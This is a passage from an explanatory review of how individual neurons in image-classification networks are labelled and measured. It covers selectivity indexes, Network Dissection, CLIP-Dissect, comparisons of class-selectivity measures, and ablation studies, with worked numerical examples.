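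Colour names are easier to attach because they describe the picture itself. Rafegas and colleagues suggest the colour-naming method of Benavente, Vanrell and Baldrich (2008), which uses fuzzy sets to let a colour belong partly to two names. A reddish orange might count as 0.6 orange and 0.4 red. Averaging these values over the neuron feature gives a score for each name, and combining the top colour with the top class gives a label such as "red mushroom". But if a red mushroom covers 30% of the picture and green leaves cover the rest, the top colour is green. Giving more weight to pixels that have the same colour in every patch, as the angle index does, would help if the leaves vary more in colour than the mushroom.

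### Orientation and symmetry

Rafegas and colleagues intended the colour index as a model for indexes of other low-level properties, and the class index as a model for high-level ones. The doctoral thesis on the framework, CVC's *Color in Visual Recognition* (2017), adds indexes for orientation and symmetry and proposes using the indexes together to label and classify all the neurons in a network. It also examines colour together with the fineness of patterns, and finds that colour neurons in the network's first layer detect coarse edges, while brightness neurons cover a wider range from coarse to fine, similar to the arrangement in brain area V1.

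The software package, CVC-Color's *nefesi (Neuron Feature and Selectivity Indexes)*, includes all four indexes. A high orientation score means that a neuron is sensitive to the angle of a pattern, and a high symmetry score means that it is sensitive to mirror symmetry. CVC-Color defines selectivity by how much the activation falls when the property changes, so one way to calculate an orientation index is to rotate the top-scoring patches and measure the loss:

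index = 1 − mean activation for rotated patches / mean activation for original patches

Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 50 for their original patches, and we rotate the patches by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A neuron for round spots stays at 50, so its index is 0. A neuron for edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right falls to 0 each time, including at the half-turn, which moves the dark side to the right, so its index is 1. A neuron for upright bars falls to 0 for the two quarter-turns but stays at 50 for the half-turn, which leaves a bar unchanged. Its mean is 16.7 and its index is 0.67, even though it responds only to upright bars.

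Neuroscientists avoid this by comparing the preferred angle only with the angle 90 degrees away, as in a figure in ZFIN, a database of zebrafish research. The bar neuron would then score 1. For deep neurons, either calculation measures something broader than a preference for lines at one angle. For example, a dog-face neuron might lose most of its activation when the face is upside down, because most dogs in photographs are the right way up.

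A symmetry index can compare each patch with its mirror image in the same way. Its definition has to specify the axis, because the edge neuron stops responding when left and right are swapped but is unaffected when top and bottom are. Neither swap affects the bar neuron. The mirror test also can't distinguish a preference for symmetrical patterns from indifference to mirroring. A neuron that responds equally to dogs facing left and right would keep its activation, even though a dog in profile isn't symmetrical. To test for a preference for symmetry, we could replace the right half of each patch with a mirror image of the left half. If the neuron prefers symmetrical patterns, its activation should rise for patches that weren't symmetrical before.

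### Breaking a deep neuron into earlier ones

The package also describes a deep neuron by finding highly related neurons in an earlier layer and displaying their neuron features as a set of simpler parts. CVC-Color calls this hierarchical decomposition.

One way to measure how much an earlier neuron contributes to a neuron in the next layer is to multiply the earlier neuron's activation by the weight connecting them. Suppose that, at one position, a ladybug neuron receives input from three earlier neurons. The red-curve neuron has an activation of 20 and a weight of 0.5, the black-spot neuron has an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.4, and the green-texture neuron has an activation of 30 and a weight of −0.1. Their contributions are 10, 4 and −3, which add up to 11. The green-texture neuron is the most active, but it lowers the ladybug neuron's activation. Displaying the most active earlier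 neurons would therefore wrongly suggest that green texture helps activate the ladybug neuron. Ranking neurons by weight alone could also mislead, by including neurons that are inactive for ladybugs.

Unlike a ranking, which helps researchers understand a layer, CVC-Color's image decomposition helps them understand how the network represents a single image. At each position in the image, it finds the neurons with the highest activations and shows their neuron features. For a photograph of a ladybug on a leaf, these might show red and green edges in early layers and a whole ladybug in the fifth layer.

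### Network Dissection

An index measures only a property that the researcher chose beforehand. Another approach is to compare each neuron with a long list of concepts, which can include more than the classes the network learned, and label it with the best match. Zhou and colleagues describe an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, in which a fifth-layer neuron responds to beds. "Bed" isn't one of the scenes, so a class index would divide the neuron's patches among bedrooms, youth hostels and other rooms. A list that includes furniture can label the neuron "bed".

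Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses photographs in which people have outlined the regions that show each concept. Zhou and colleagues used a version with 1,198 concepts. The method has four steps:

1. Run all the photographs through the network and record the neuron's feature maps.
2. Choose a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed.
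3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its photograph and mark the area above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked areas with the outlined regions for each concept, and take the concept with the highest overlap ratio as the label.

The overlap ratio is known as intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels in both the marked area and the concept's regions / pixels in either of them

The pixels are added up over the whole dataset before dividing. For example, a dataset of 1,000 photographs, each 100 × 100 pixels, has 10 million pixels. The marked area is 0.5% of these, or 50,000 pixels. The table compares this area with three concepts.

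| Concept | Pixels in its regions | Pixels also marked | Pixels in either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 200,000 | 40,000 | 210,000 | 0.19 |
| Animal | 600,000 | 48,000 | 602,000 | 0.08 |
| Cat | 80,000 | 5,000 | 125,000 | 0.04 |

The neuron's label is "dog", with a ratio of 0.19. "Animal" has a lower ratio, even though 96% of the marked pixels show an animal and only 80% show a dog, because the neuron leaves most of the animal regions unmarked.

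The fixed threshold limits how high the ratio can be, so 0.19 is better than it sounds. With only 50,000 marked pixels, the ratio cannot exceed 50,000 / 200,000 = 0.25 for "dog" or 0.083 for "animal". A perfect animal detector could therefore get a lower ratio than a mediocre dog detector. The method favours concepts that cover about as much of the dataset as the marked area does, and ratios for concepts of different sizes are hard to compare.

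Because the comparison uses regions, Network Dissection shows which part of a photograph excites a neuron. If a neuron responds to the leaves under ladybugs, its top-scoring photographs all have the label "ladybug", but the marked areas lie on the leaves. But people have to outline the leaves first, and the method can't find a concept that they left out. According to Zhou and colleagues, Network Dissection also showed that single neurons match concepts better than random weighted mixtures of a layer's neurons do. This supports labelling neurons individually, although other mixtures might match better.

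### Labels without outlined regions

Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect (2022) removes the need for outlines by using CLIP, which matches images with text. The researcher supplies unlabelled photographs and a list of words, and CLIP scores how well each word fits each photograph. The method then compares each word's scores with the neuron's activations across all the photographs, and labels the neuron with the word whose scores agree best.

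Suppose a neuron's activations for four photographs are 9, 8, 1 and 0. CLIP's scores for "dog" are 0.30, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.17, and its scores for "grass" are 0.25, 0.15, 0.26 and 0.16. "Dog" is the better label because its scores are highest for the two photographs that activate the neuron most. In practice, the scoring formula gives more weight to photographs with high activations and penalises words that fit almost every photograph, such as "picture".

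Changing the vocabulary only requires a new word list, which makes it practical to use thousands of words, as Dorszewski and colleagues did for vision transformers. But CLIP scores whole photographs, so the leaf neuron could get the label "ladybug". CLIP's mistakes also carry over to the labels. If CLIP confuses two kinds of flower, a neuron that distinguishes them perfectly may still get the wrong name.

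Both labelling methods also lose information that a ranking keeps. Every neuron has a best match, even if the match is poor, so a label means little without its score. A list of labels doesn't show that two "dog" neurons differ in how much they depend on colour. Using labels and indexes together describes a neuron more fully, because the label names what it responds to and the indexes measure how strongly its activation depends on particular properties.

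### Testing whether a label is right

A label can fit a neuron's strongest responses and still describe the neuron badly. Suppose we label a neuron using 10,000 photographs, and it is active for 100 of them. We can measure the label's precision, the share of those 100 that show the labelled concept, and its recall, the share of all the concept's photographs that activate the neuron.

| Label | Photographs with the concept | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | IoU |
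|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 4,000 | 98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Dog | 500 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Beagle | 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Precision favours the broadest label and recall favours the narrowest, so either can give a poor description a high score. IoU, calculated here by counting photographs instead of pixels, favours "dog". People usually name a neuron by looking only at its top-scoring images, which tests only precision.

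*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposed two checks for measures like these. One deletes many of the correct concept labels from the photographs, and the other adds many wrong ones. A reliable measure's score should fall in both checks, but the paper found that many common measures hardly changed. The table shows how this can happen. If we randomly delete half of the "dog" labels, 250 remain and about 45 of them are on active photographs, so recall is still 0.18. If we instead add 500 "dog" labels at random to other photographs, precision stays at about 0.90. IoU falls in both cases, to 0.15 after the deletion and 0.09 after the addition.

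Measures that account for both kinds of error can still make a neuron look more specific than it is if the concept is rare. The best single entries in *The Signs Were Always There*, for example, have an AUC of about 0.82, where 1 is perfect separation. Suppose an entry has this AUC for cats, 1% of photographs show cats, and the entry's values for photographs with and without cats follow bell curves of equal width. If we set the threshold so that 1% of the photographs without cats exceed it, about 15% of those with cats do too. Only about one in eight of the photographs above the threshold would then show a cat, so the label "cat neuron" would be wrong for most of the entry's strong responses.

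All these tests use existing photographs, in which dogs often appear with grass, leads and people. *CoSy* (2024), by Kopf and colleagues, instead gives the label to an image generator and compares the neuron's activations for the generated pictures and for control images. If "dog" is the right label, the generated dogs should excite the neuron more than the controls. Researchers can also generate unusual combinations, such as a dog on a plain white background, to check whether the neuron was responding to the grass. A weak response is harder to interpret, because the label may be wrong or the generated dogs may differ from the network's training photographs.

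## Do different class indexes agree on which neurons are selective?

Class indexes agree only weakly. A neuron can score near the top on one index and near the bottom on another, and two indexes can assign the same neuron to different classes. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures on more than 5,000 neurons in AlexNet. They concluded that none of the hidden neurons they examined should be called an object detector.

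### Precision and localist selectivity

The term comes from *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). They studied two networks with AlexNet's structure, one trained on ImageNet's classes and one on 205 kinds of scene. For each neuron, they showed paid workers the 60 images that activated it most, cropped to the region that excited it. The workers named the common theme, such as "car" or "vertical lines", and marked the images that didn't fit. Precision here is the share of the 60 that fit, so it is 0.83 if the theme is lamps and 50 of the images show them. Around 60% of the neurons in each layer scored above 0.75, the cut-off for a reliable theme. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, many of those neurons responded to objects, including 15 to buildings, although its training images had no object labels.

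Gale and colleagues used class labels instead of workers, so their version of precision is the share of the 60 images that belongs to the most common ImageNet class among them. This is stricter for neurons that respond to several related classes, such as breeds of dog.

Localist selectivity is stricter still. A neuron passes only if every image of one class activates it more than any image of any other class, so a single badly lit photo of a ladybug can disqualify a ladybug neuron. Bowers and colleagues found neurons that passed in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, but only when the network had to remember several words at once rather than learn one word at a time. Gale and colleagues suggest this may be because distributed patterns for several words blend ambiguously, while separate neurons for each word do not. An image classifier handles one image at a time,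 so it doesn't face this problem.

### Hits and false alarms

To find out how well a neuron detects a class, we can choose a threshold for its activation and calculate two rates:

- hit rate = images of the class above the threshold / all images of the class
- false-alarm rate = images of other classes above the threshold / all images of other classes

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes with 50 images each. A neuron outputs 10 for 60% of the ladybug images (its hit rate, or recall) and for 1% of all other images, and 0 otherwise. Its mean activation is 6 for ladybugs and 0.1 for the rest, so its CCMAS, the difference between these means divided by their sum, is 5.9 / 6.1 = 0.97. But it is active for only 30 ladybug images and about 500 others, so about 94% of the images that activate it show something else.

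CCMAS misses this because it compares averages, which don't depend on how many images there are. The neuron is 60 times as likely to respond to a ladybug image as to any other, but there are 999 times as many other images. In a dataset with ten classes, the same rates would give the same CCMAS, but about 87% of the images that activate the neuron would show ladybugs. For a neuron that is either on or off, with 1,000 equally sized classes, CCMAS must exceed 0.998 before most of the images that activate it belong to its preferred class.

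| Measure for the ladybug neuron | Score |
|---|---|
| CCMAS | 0.97 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.01 |
| Share of activating images that show ladybugs | 0.06 |
| Correlation between activation and the ladybug label | 0.18 |
| Rafegas class index | About 0.1 |

The Rafegas class index, which counts the classes among the top 100 images, is low because all 530 images tie for first place. A random 100 of them would include about six ladybugs and images from about 90 other classes.

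The two kinds of index can also disagree in the opposite direction. Gale and colleagues constructed a neuron that activates strongly for every image and slightly more strongly for images of one class. All its top-scoring images come from that class, so its precision is 1, but its CCMAS is only 0.06.

### The comparison on AlexNet

Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They analysed 233 of the 256 neurons in the fifth convolutional layer and, in the two hidden fully connected layers, 2,738 of the 4,096 neurons in fc6 and 2,239 of the 4,096 in fc7. Leaving out misclassified photographs probably made the neurons seem more selective than they would on all images.

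They used two ways of choosing the threshold. One lowers it from the highest activation until the first image of another class appears, and then counts the hits. This gives the hit rate at perfect precision, and a variant allows 5% of the images above the threshold to be wrong. The other method tries every class and threshold to find the highest informedness:

informedness = hit rate − false-alarm rate

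No neuron passed the localist test. In fc7, 1,487 neurons (66%) had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest hit rate at perfect precision was 0.08, for an fc7 neuron that responds to monarch butterflies. This neuron had a CCMAS of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97, yet at least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the monarch images did.

The neuron with the highest informedness, 0.91, also responds to monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above its best threshold are not monarchs, and they call this its false-alarm rate. By their definition, though, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 9%, because informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and the hit rate can't exceed 1. With 1,241 monarchs and about 720,000 other images, a false-alarm rate of 9% would mean about 65,000 false alarms, or 98%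 of the images above the threshold. The published figure is therefore slightly too high, but most of the images above the threshold could still show something other than monarchs.

The measures correlate weakly with each other. This table includes the number of classes among a neuron's top 100 images, with the sign reversed so that fewer classes count as more selective.

| | Precision | CCMAS | Hit rate at 95% precision | Highest informedness |
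|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few classes in the top 100 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Precision | | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| CCMAS | | | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Hit rate at 95% precision | | | | 0.10 |

The first row is a good guide to the Rafegas class index as used for VGG-M. The index should agree fairly well with precision, since both use only the top-scoring images. But a correlation of 0.22 with informedness means the index accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how well neurons separate a class from the rest.

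The measures can also disagree about which class a neuron prefers. One fc7 neuron has a CCMAS of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top-scoring images is orangutans, at 14%. Scores this close are typical in fc7, where the average CCMAS is 0.85 for the preferred class and 0.83 for the second-best class. A high CCMAS therefore doesn't mean that a neuron is selective for only one class.

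This is partly because some neurons are silent for most images, so a few strong responses can give almost any class a high CCMAS. When Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to have a high class index, precision generally rose with the index, but less consistently when the reward for selectivity was strong. They suggest that a network can maximise the index by making its neurons inactive for most images, which doesn't maximise precision.

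### Asking people about synthesised images

Another way to judge selectivity is to generate images that excite a neuron and see whether people recognise anything in them. The images are made by activation maximisation, which repeatedly adjusts the input to an image generator to increase the neuron's activation. Gale and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 3,299 neurons and arranged each neuron's images in a grid. The 333 participants each saw 51 or 52 grids, and five or six people judged each grid. They decided whether the images had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if so.

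| Layer | "Yes" answers | Neurons with at least 80% "yes" | Of these, name matches the most active image | Of these, name matches the CCMAS class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth convolutional layer | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| Output layer | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

The method worked well in the output layer, which has one neuron per class and serves as a control, so its poor results in the hidden layers don't simply mean that the generated images are unrecognisable. The figure for matches in the fifth convolutional layer is rough, however, because 4.3% of its 256 neurons is only 11. For one of these neurons, participants saw dogs in the generated images and the most activating photograph showed a flat-coated retriever, but the highest CCMAS was for computer monitors.

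Participants had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. The results therefore show that few hidden neurons in AlexNet have preferred images of a recognisable object, but the other neurons may still have a consistent preference.

### Bus neurons in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet

AlexNet is an old network, so Gale and colleagues also examined 49 neurons in a VGG-16 trained on scenes and two versions of GoogLeNet, one trained on scenes and the other on ImageNet. Network Dissection, which compares activations with outlined regions, had labelled all 49 as bus detectors. The researchers tested the neurons on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed school buses, trolleybuses or minibuses.

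All 49 neurons responded more strongly on average to buses than to other images, but even for the best one, only 58 of the top 100 photographs showed buses. In the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet, the neuron with the highest Network Dissection score had no buses in its top 100. One VGG-16 neuron had a mean activation of 158 for buses and 15 for everything else, giving a CCMAS of 0.82. It was active for 99% of the buses and 49% of the other photographs.

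These neurons are poor at identifying buses on their own, but they have a very strong preference for them. A random set of 100 photographs would contain even one bus less than a third of the time, compared with the 58 buses here. The labels may also exaggerate the errors, because a photograph labelled "traffic light" counts as a false alarm even if there is a bus behind the light.

### Can a neuron detect an object without identifying the class?

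Gale and colleagues accept that the dispute is partly about terminology. They suggest that a neuron could reasonably count as an object detector if it has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The ladybug neuron in the example has 30 hits, 20 misses and about 500 false alarms, so it meets the first condition but not the second.

The evidence for object detectors comes from a less demanding test. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that responds to aeroplanes in a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. "Aeroplane" was not one of the training labels, although some scenes, such as runways and hangars, often contain one. On ImageNet photographs, a threshold on this neuron's activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of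 the share of aeroplane images above the threshold and the share of other images below it.

Balanced accuracy gives aeroplanes and everything else equal weight, however rare aeroplanes are. Suppose the neuron correctly classifies 85.6% of aeroplanes and 85.6% of other images, and we test it on 50,000 photographs, of which 100 show aeroplanes. It would find 86 of the aeroplanes and raise about 7,200 false alarms. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + informedness) / 2, so it is informedness on a different scale. The monarch neuron, with an informedness of 0.91, has a balanced accuracy of 95.5%, higher than the aeroplane neuron's. Researchers can therefore use the same two rates to describe a neuron as a good detector or a very poor one, depending on whether they account for how rare the class is.

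A neuron may also appear to make errors because it detects something that several classes share. A wheel detector should respond to buses, cars and bicycles, so whichever of these classes it is scored on, its responses to the other two count as false alarms. Zhou and colleagues' 2014 study describes objects as a distributed code for scenes, because a bed or a lamp can help to identify several kinds of room. In their scene network, the number of neurons for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54). Gale and colleagues think that one of their monarch neurons responds to an unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes.

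Neurons can also identify a class in combination. Suppose the network has two ladybug neurons, each with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. Both would be active for 36% of ladybugs but only 0.01% of other images, giving 18 hits and about 5 false alarms. Requiring both to be active raises the share of detections that are correct from 6% to 78%. Combining real neurons would help less, because an image that wrongly activates one, such as a red beetle, is likely to activate the other.

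*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) found evidence that recognizing most object classes takes a combination of neurons. For most of the classes it tested, the precision of even the best single neurons in the fifth convolutional layer fell sharply as the hit rate rose. Most classes needed about 30 to 40 neurons to reach 90% of the whole layer's performance, though people, cars and cats needed only a few.

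These arguments make it reasonable to call a neuron a detector of a feature, but not of a class such as "monarch". Researchers who use them also need to name the shared feature and measure the neuron's hits and false alarms for it, because otherwise any false alarm could count as a success for some unnamed concept. Zhou and colleagues' 2014 study did this for some neurons by comparing their active regions with outlined objects in another dataset, and it reported high scores for many of them.

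### What the top-scoring images leave out

Precision and the Rafegas class index both describe only a neuron's strongest responses. For one monarch neuron in fc6, 95 of the top 100 images are monarchs, so its Rafegas class index would be at least 0.95. But those 95 are fewer than 8% of the monarchs in the dataset, and 72 other monarchs don't activate the neuron at all.

A neuron may also respond weakly to different things than it responds to strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a neuron in the last stage of ResNet-50 that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Another neuron in the same stage responds to different kinds of birds at different activation levels. A class index based on the top 100 images would miss the first neuron's response to dogs. The appendix to *CLIP-Dissect* (2022)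 shows the same problem with automatic labels. The labels fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images sampled from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things.

The network uses these weaker responses. Oikarinen and Weng switched off each neuron in ResNet-50 and measured how much the network's predictions changed for each of 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect. That is more than their 0.2% share of the images, but even the top 5,000 accounted for less than a third of the effect.

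Looking only at the strongest responses can also hide a network's mistakes. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) gives an example in which a bias the network had learned was visible in images that produced middling activations in an output neuron, but not in the neuron's top-scoring images. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) warns that a high activation threshold can make a layer look uninterpretable even though its lower activations follow a clear pattern.

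Recent work continues this practice. To judge whether a neuron is selective, Dravid and colleagues take the 20 images out of 50,000 that activate the neuron most, show them to a vision-language model, and ask it whether a single concept explains them all. They checked the effect of changing the number of images and tested the method by predicting responses to held-out images. The held-out test is more useful for this problem, provided it includes images that activate the neuron weakly as well as strongly.

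### Comparisons since 2020

A newer comparison, *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025), tested four measures of face selectivity in a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. One was a face selectivity index, with the cut-off set where the response to faces is about twice the response to other things. Another was d-prime, which divides the difference between the two mean responses by the spread of the responses. The other two were statistical tests.

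When Lado and Dobs treated each position in a feature map as a separate neuron, they classed up to 20% as selective using the face selectivity index, but at most 3% using the other measures. When they combined all the positions of a filter, d-prime gave the highest percentage, up to 35%. Only the face selectivity index rose clearly with depth. This is a reason to be cautious about claims that class selectivity rises with depth, because part of the evidence comes from CCMAS, which, like the face selectivity index, compares mean responses.

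The disagreement mattered less when the measures were used to choose groups of neurons. A simple classifier trained to recognise individual people from the activations of 96 neurons had similar accuracy whichever of the four measures selected the neurons. Indexes that rank neurons differently can therefore still pick out groups with similarly useful information.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) proposes an index that would detect neurons like the one for maypoles and chainsaws. It measures how surprising the link between a neuron and each concept would be by chance, then divides the score for one concept by the total for all concepts. A neuron with two equally strong links could score at most 0.5 for either concept. The index was designed for networks that process tables of data, and its scores tend to be higher when the list of concepts is shorter, so comparisons between vision networks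 would need a fixed list.

A broader test in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* suggests which measures to trust. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng applied their two checks, deleting correct labels and adding wrong ones, to 18 measures of how well a concept fits a neuron. Only five passed both: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision among top-scoring images failed, as did balanced accuracy and the difference between two mean activations, which is the numerator of the CCMAS formula. Measures failed mainly because some concepts are rare. Several that worked for concepts in more than 10% of images failed to detect wrong labels for rare concepts, and a typical ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the images.

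Another test used neurons whose correct label is known, such as those in an output layer. A measure scored 1 if it ranked every correct label above every wrong one. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, compared with 0.70 for the difference between means and 0.67 for precision among top-scoring images.

Calculating the correlation requires labels for every image, which are expensive if people have to provide them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that checking one label for one neuron this way would cost about $600. They reduced the cost about 150-fold by choosing the most informative images and combining the raters' answers more carefully. Raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 50 of 50,000 images show ladybugs, a single rater with that error rate would wrongly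 mark about 6,500 other images as ladybugs. ImageNet images already have class labels, though, so researchers can calculate the correlation for every neuron and class with little extra work.

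## What happens to accuracy when class-selective neurons are removed?

Removing a single class-selective neuron usually has almost no effect on a network's overall accuracy, but it can make the network much worse at recognising one or two classes. Researchers test this by ablation, switching off a neuron in a trained network and measuring what changes. A selectivity index describes only what a neuron responds to, so researchers use ablation to find out whether the network's answers depend on that response.

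### How to switch off a neuron

To ablate a convolutional neuron, researchers hold its whole feature map at fixed values for every image, so that it carries no information about the image. They leave the rest of the network unchanged, run the test images again, and record how far accuracy falls or the loss rises. The loss is the error measure that training minimises. It rises when the network gives the correct class a lower probability, even if its top choice stays the same, so it reflects changes too small to affect accuracy.

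Removing a neuron usually means fixing its activation at 0 or at its mean. If a neuron's activation is always between 9 and 11, the next layer's weights are adapted to an input of about 10, so setting the neuron to 0 could reduce accuracy a lot even though the neuron carried little information. Setting it to its mean avoids this. But if a neuron outputs 50 for one image in 100 and 0 for the rest, 0 is its normal output and it never produces its mean of 0.5.

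Morcos and colleagues tried both 0 and the mean on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Using the mean did significantly more damage, so they used 0 in their other experiments. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, also used 0, but found the mean slightly less damaging in a few cases. Neither value is neutral for every neuron, so small differences in damage between neurons may partly reflect the choice of value.

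Zhou and colleagues switched neurons off by setting their weights and bias to 0. This gives an activation of 0 if ReLU directly follows the filter, but batch normalisation between the two can turn the filter's output of 0 into a positive number, which would leave the neuron with a constant positive activation.

### Overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues removed neurons one at a time from three networks: a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits; an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10; and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They compared each neuron's CCMAS, the contrast between its mean activation for its preferred class and for the other classes, with how much removing the neuron harmed the network's performance.

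For two of the networks, they report Spearman's rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage done by removing it. The correlation is 1 if both measures rank the neurons in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It was 0.095 for MNIST, where removing many of the highly selective neurons did very little damage. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. In ResNet-50, removing selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

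The negative correlation on CIFAR-10 between a neuron's class selectivity and the accuracy lost by removing it came almost entirely from the early layers. In the later layers, where class selectivity is highest, Morcos and colleagues found no relationship between the two. They got similar results when they used mutual information instead of class selectivity.

Other measures do predict which neurons matter more. Researchers who prune networks, shrinking them by removing neurons, have found that the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights predicts well how much accuracy the network loses when the filter is removed. Morcos and colleagues found no correlation between this sum and class selectivity in ResNet-50, and a negative one in the CIFAR-10 network. They suggested that highly selective neurons might even harm performance, and that studying them could be a misleading way to understand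 a network.

### Accuracy for each class

Zhou and colleagues replied that averaging accuracy over all classes hides the effect of selective neurons on individual classes. In their AlexNet for 365 kinds of scene, removing the neuron selective for beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 points for bedrooms.

Both results are possible because the test set has 200 images for each of the 365 classes, so overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. The drops for youth hostels and bedrooms add up to 38 points, which means the network misclassified 76 more images of these two scenes, out of 73,000 test images. That lowers overall accuracy by 0.10 points, about half of the total drop.

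Two hypothetical neurons show why the choice of measure matters so much.

| Neuron | Effect of removal | Drop in overall accuracy (points) | Largest drop for one class (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for one class | That class loses 30 points and the others lose nothing | 0.08 | 30 |
| Edge detector that every class uses | Every class loses 0.5 points | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing the edge detector lowers overall accuracy about six times as much as removing the selective neuron, but removing the selective neuron lowers accuracy on the worst-affected class 60 times as much. In a network with many neurons of both types, selectivity would correlate negatively with the drop in overall accuracy and positively with the drop for the worst-affected class.

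Zhou and colleagues found that removing a single neuron from a scene-recognition network never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 percentage point. But for more than half of the neurons in the fifth layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

The largest drop in accuracy among 365 classes will be above 0 even if the removed neuron has no special role. If removing it switches about four images in each class from right to wrong and another four from wrong to right, the average class loses nothing, but accuracy on the worst-affected class would still fall by about 4 points by chance. A better comparison than 0 is the drop from removing random mixtures of a layer's neurons, which Zhou and colleagues measured as a control. Removing single neurons lowered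 accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing these mixtures did, both in AlexNet and in a ResNet18.

They also looked for the neurons that matter most to each class by repeatedly removing whichever neuron lowered that class's accuracy most. Removing five neurons lowered a class's accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, from an average of 50.6% to about 10%. Removing the same number of neurons at random made almost no difference. A few of the layer's 256 neurons are therefore crucial for any given class. But they chose these neurons by how much accuracy fell without them, so a selectivity index might not identify the same ones.

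### Can an index predict the damage?

Zhou and colleagues record a drop in accuracy as a negative number, so a negative correlation means that removing more selective neurons does more damage. They describe the correlation between class selectivity and the change in accuracy for the worst-affected class as particularly strong. Barrett and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the original study, put it at about −0.22 and call it relatively weak. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank, so "weak" is the better description.

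Zhou and colleagues also tested whether indexes can predict which class loses the most accuracy when a neuron is removed. They trained a simple classifier on the fifth-layer neurons of three copies of the scene network and tested it on two other copies. Given a neuron's selectivity score for each class, it correctly named the worst-affected class for 38.08% of the neurons, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. Using scores for how well the neuron's activations match outlined concepts instead gave 38.67%, only three more correct answers out of 512.

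An index therefore gives a useful clue to a neuron's role, but for about six neurons in ten, the class that loses the most accuracy when the neuron is removed isn't its preferred one. For example, a neuron might respond most strongly, on average, to bedrooms, but removing it could hurt accuracy more on youth hostels, because the network may have other ways to recognise a bedroom and few ways to recognise a youth hostel.

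### Why removing a neuron can help

Removing a selective neuron can also improve accuracy for other classes. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, studied this in AlexNet and VGG-19. They removed neurons one at a time from two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, which have 4,096 neurons each. They measured the damage as the percentage change in the loss:

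loss ratio = 100 × (loss after removal − original loss) / original loss

A positive loss ratio means removal made the network worse. In AlexNet's fc6, the median ratio was 0.053, an increase of about one part in 2,000. The table shows the rank correlation between the loss ratio and selectivity, which is calculated with the same contrast ratio as CCMAS.

| Layer | AlexNet | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| fc6 | −0.43 | −0.32 |
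| fc7 | −0.09 | −0.10 |

The loss ratio rises with damage, so a negative correlation means that removing more selective neurons does less damage. Kanda and colleagues found the same tendency in most of the convolutional layers, whereas Morcos and colleagues had found it mainly in early layers. Kanda and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training may explain the discrepancy.

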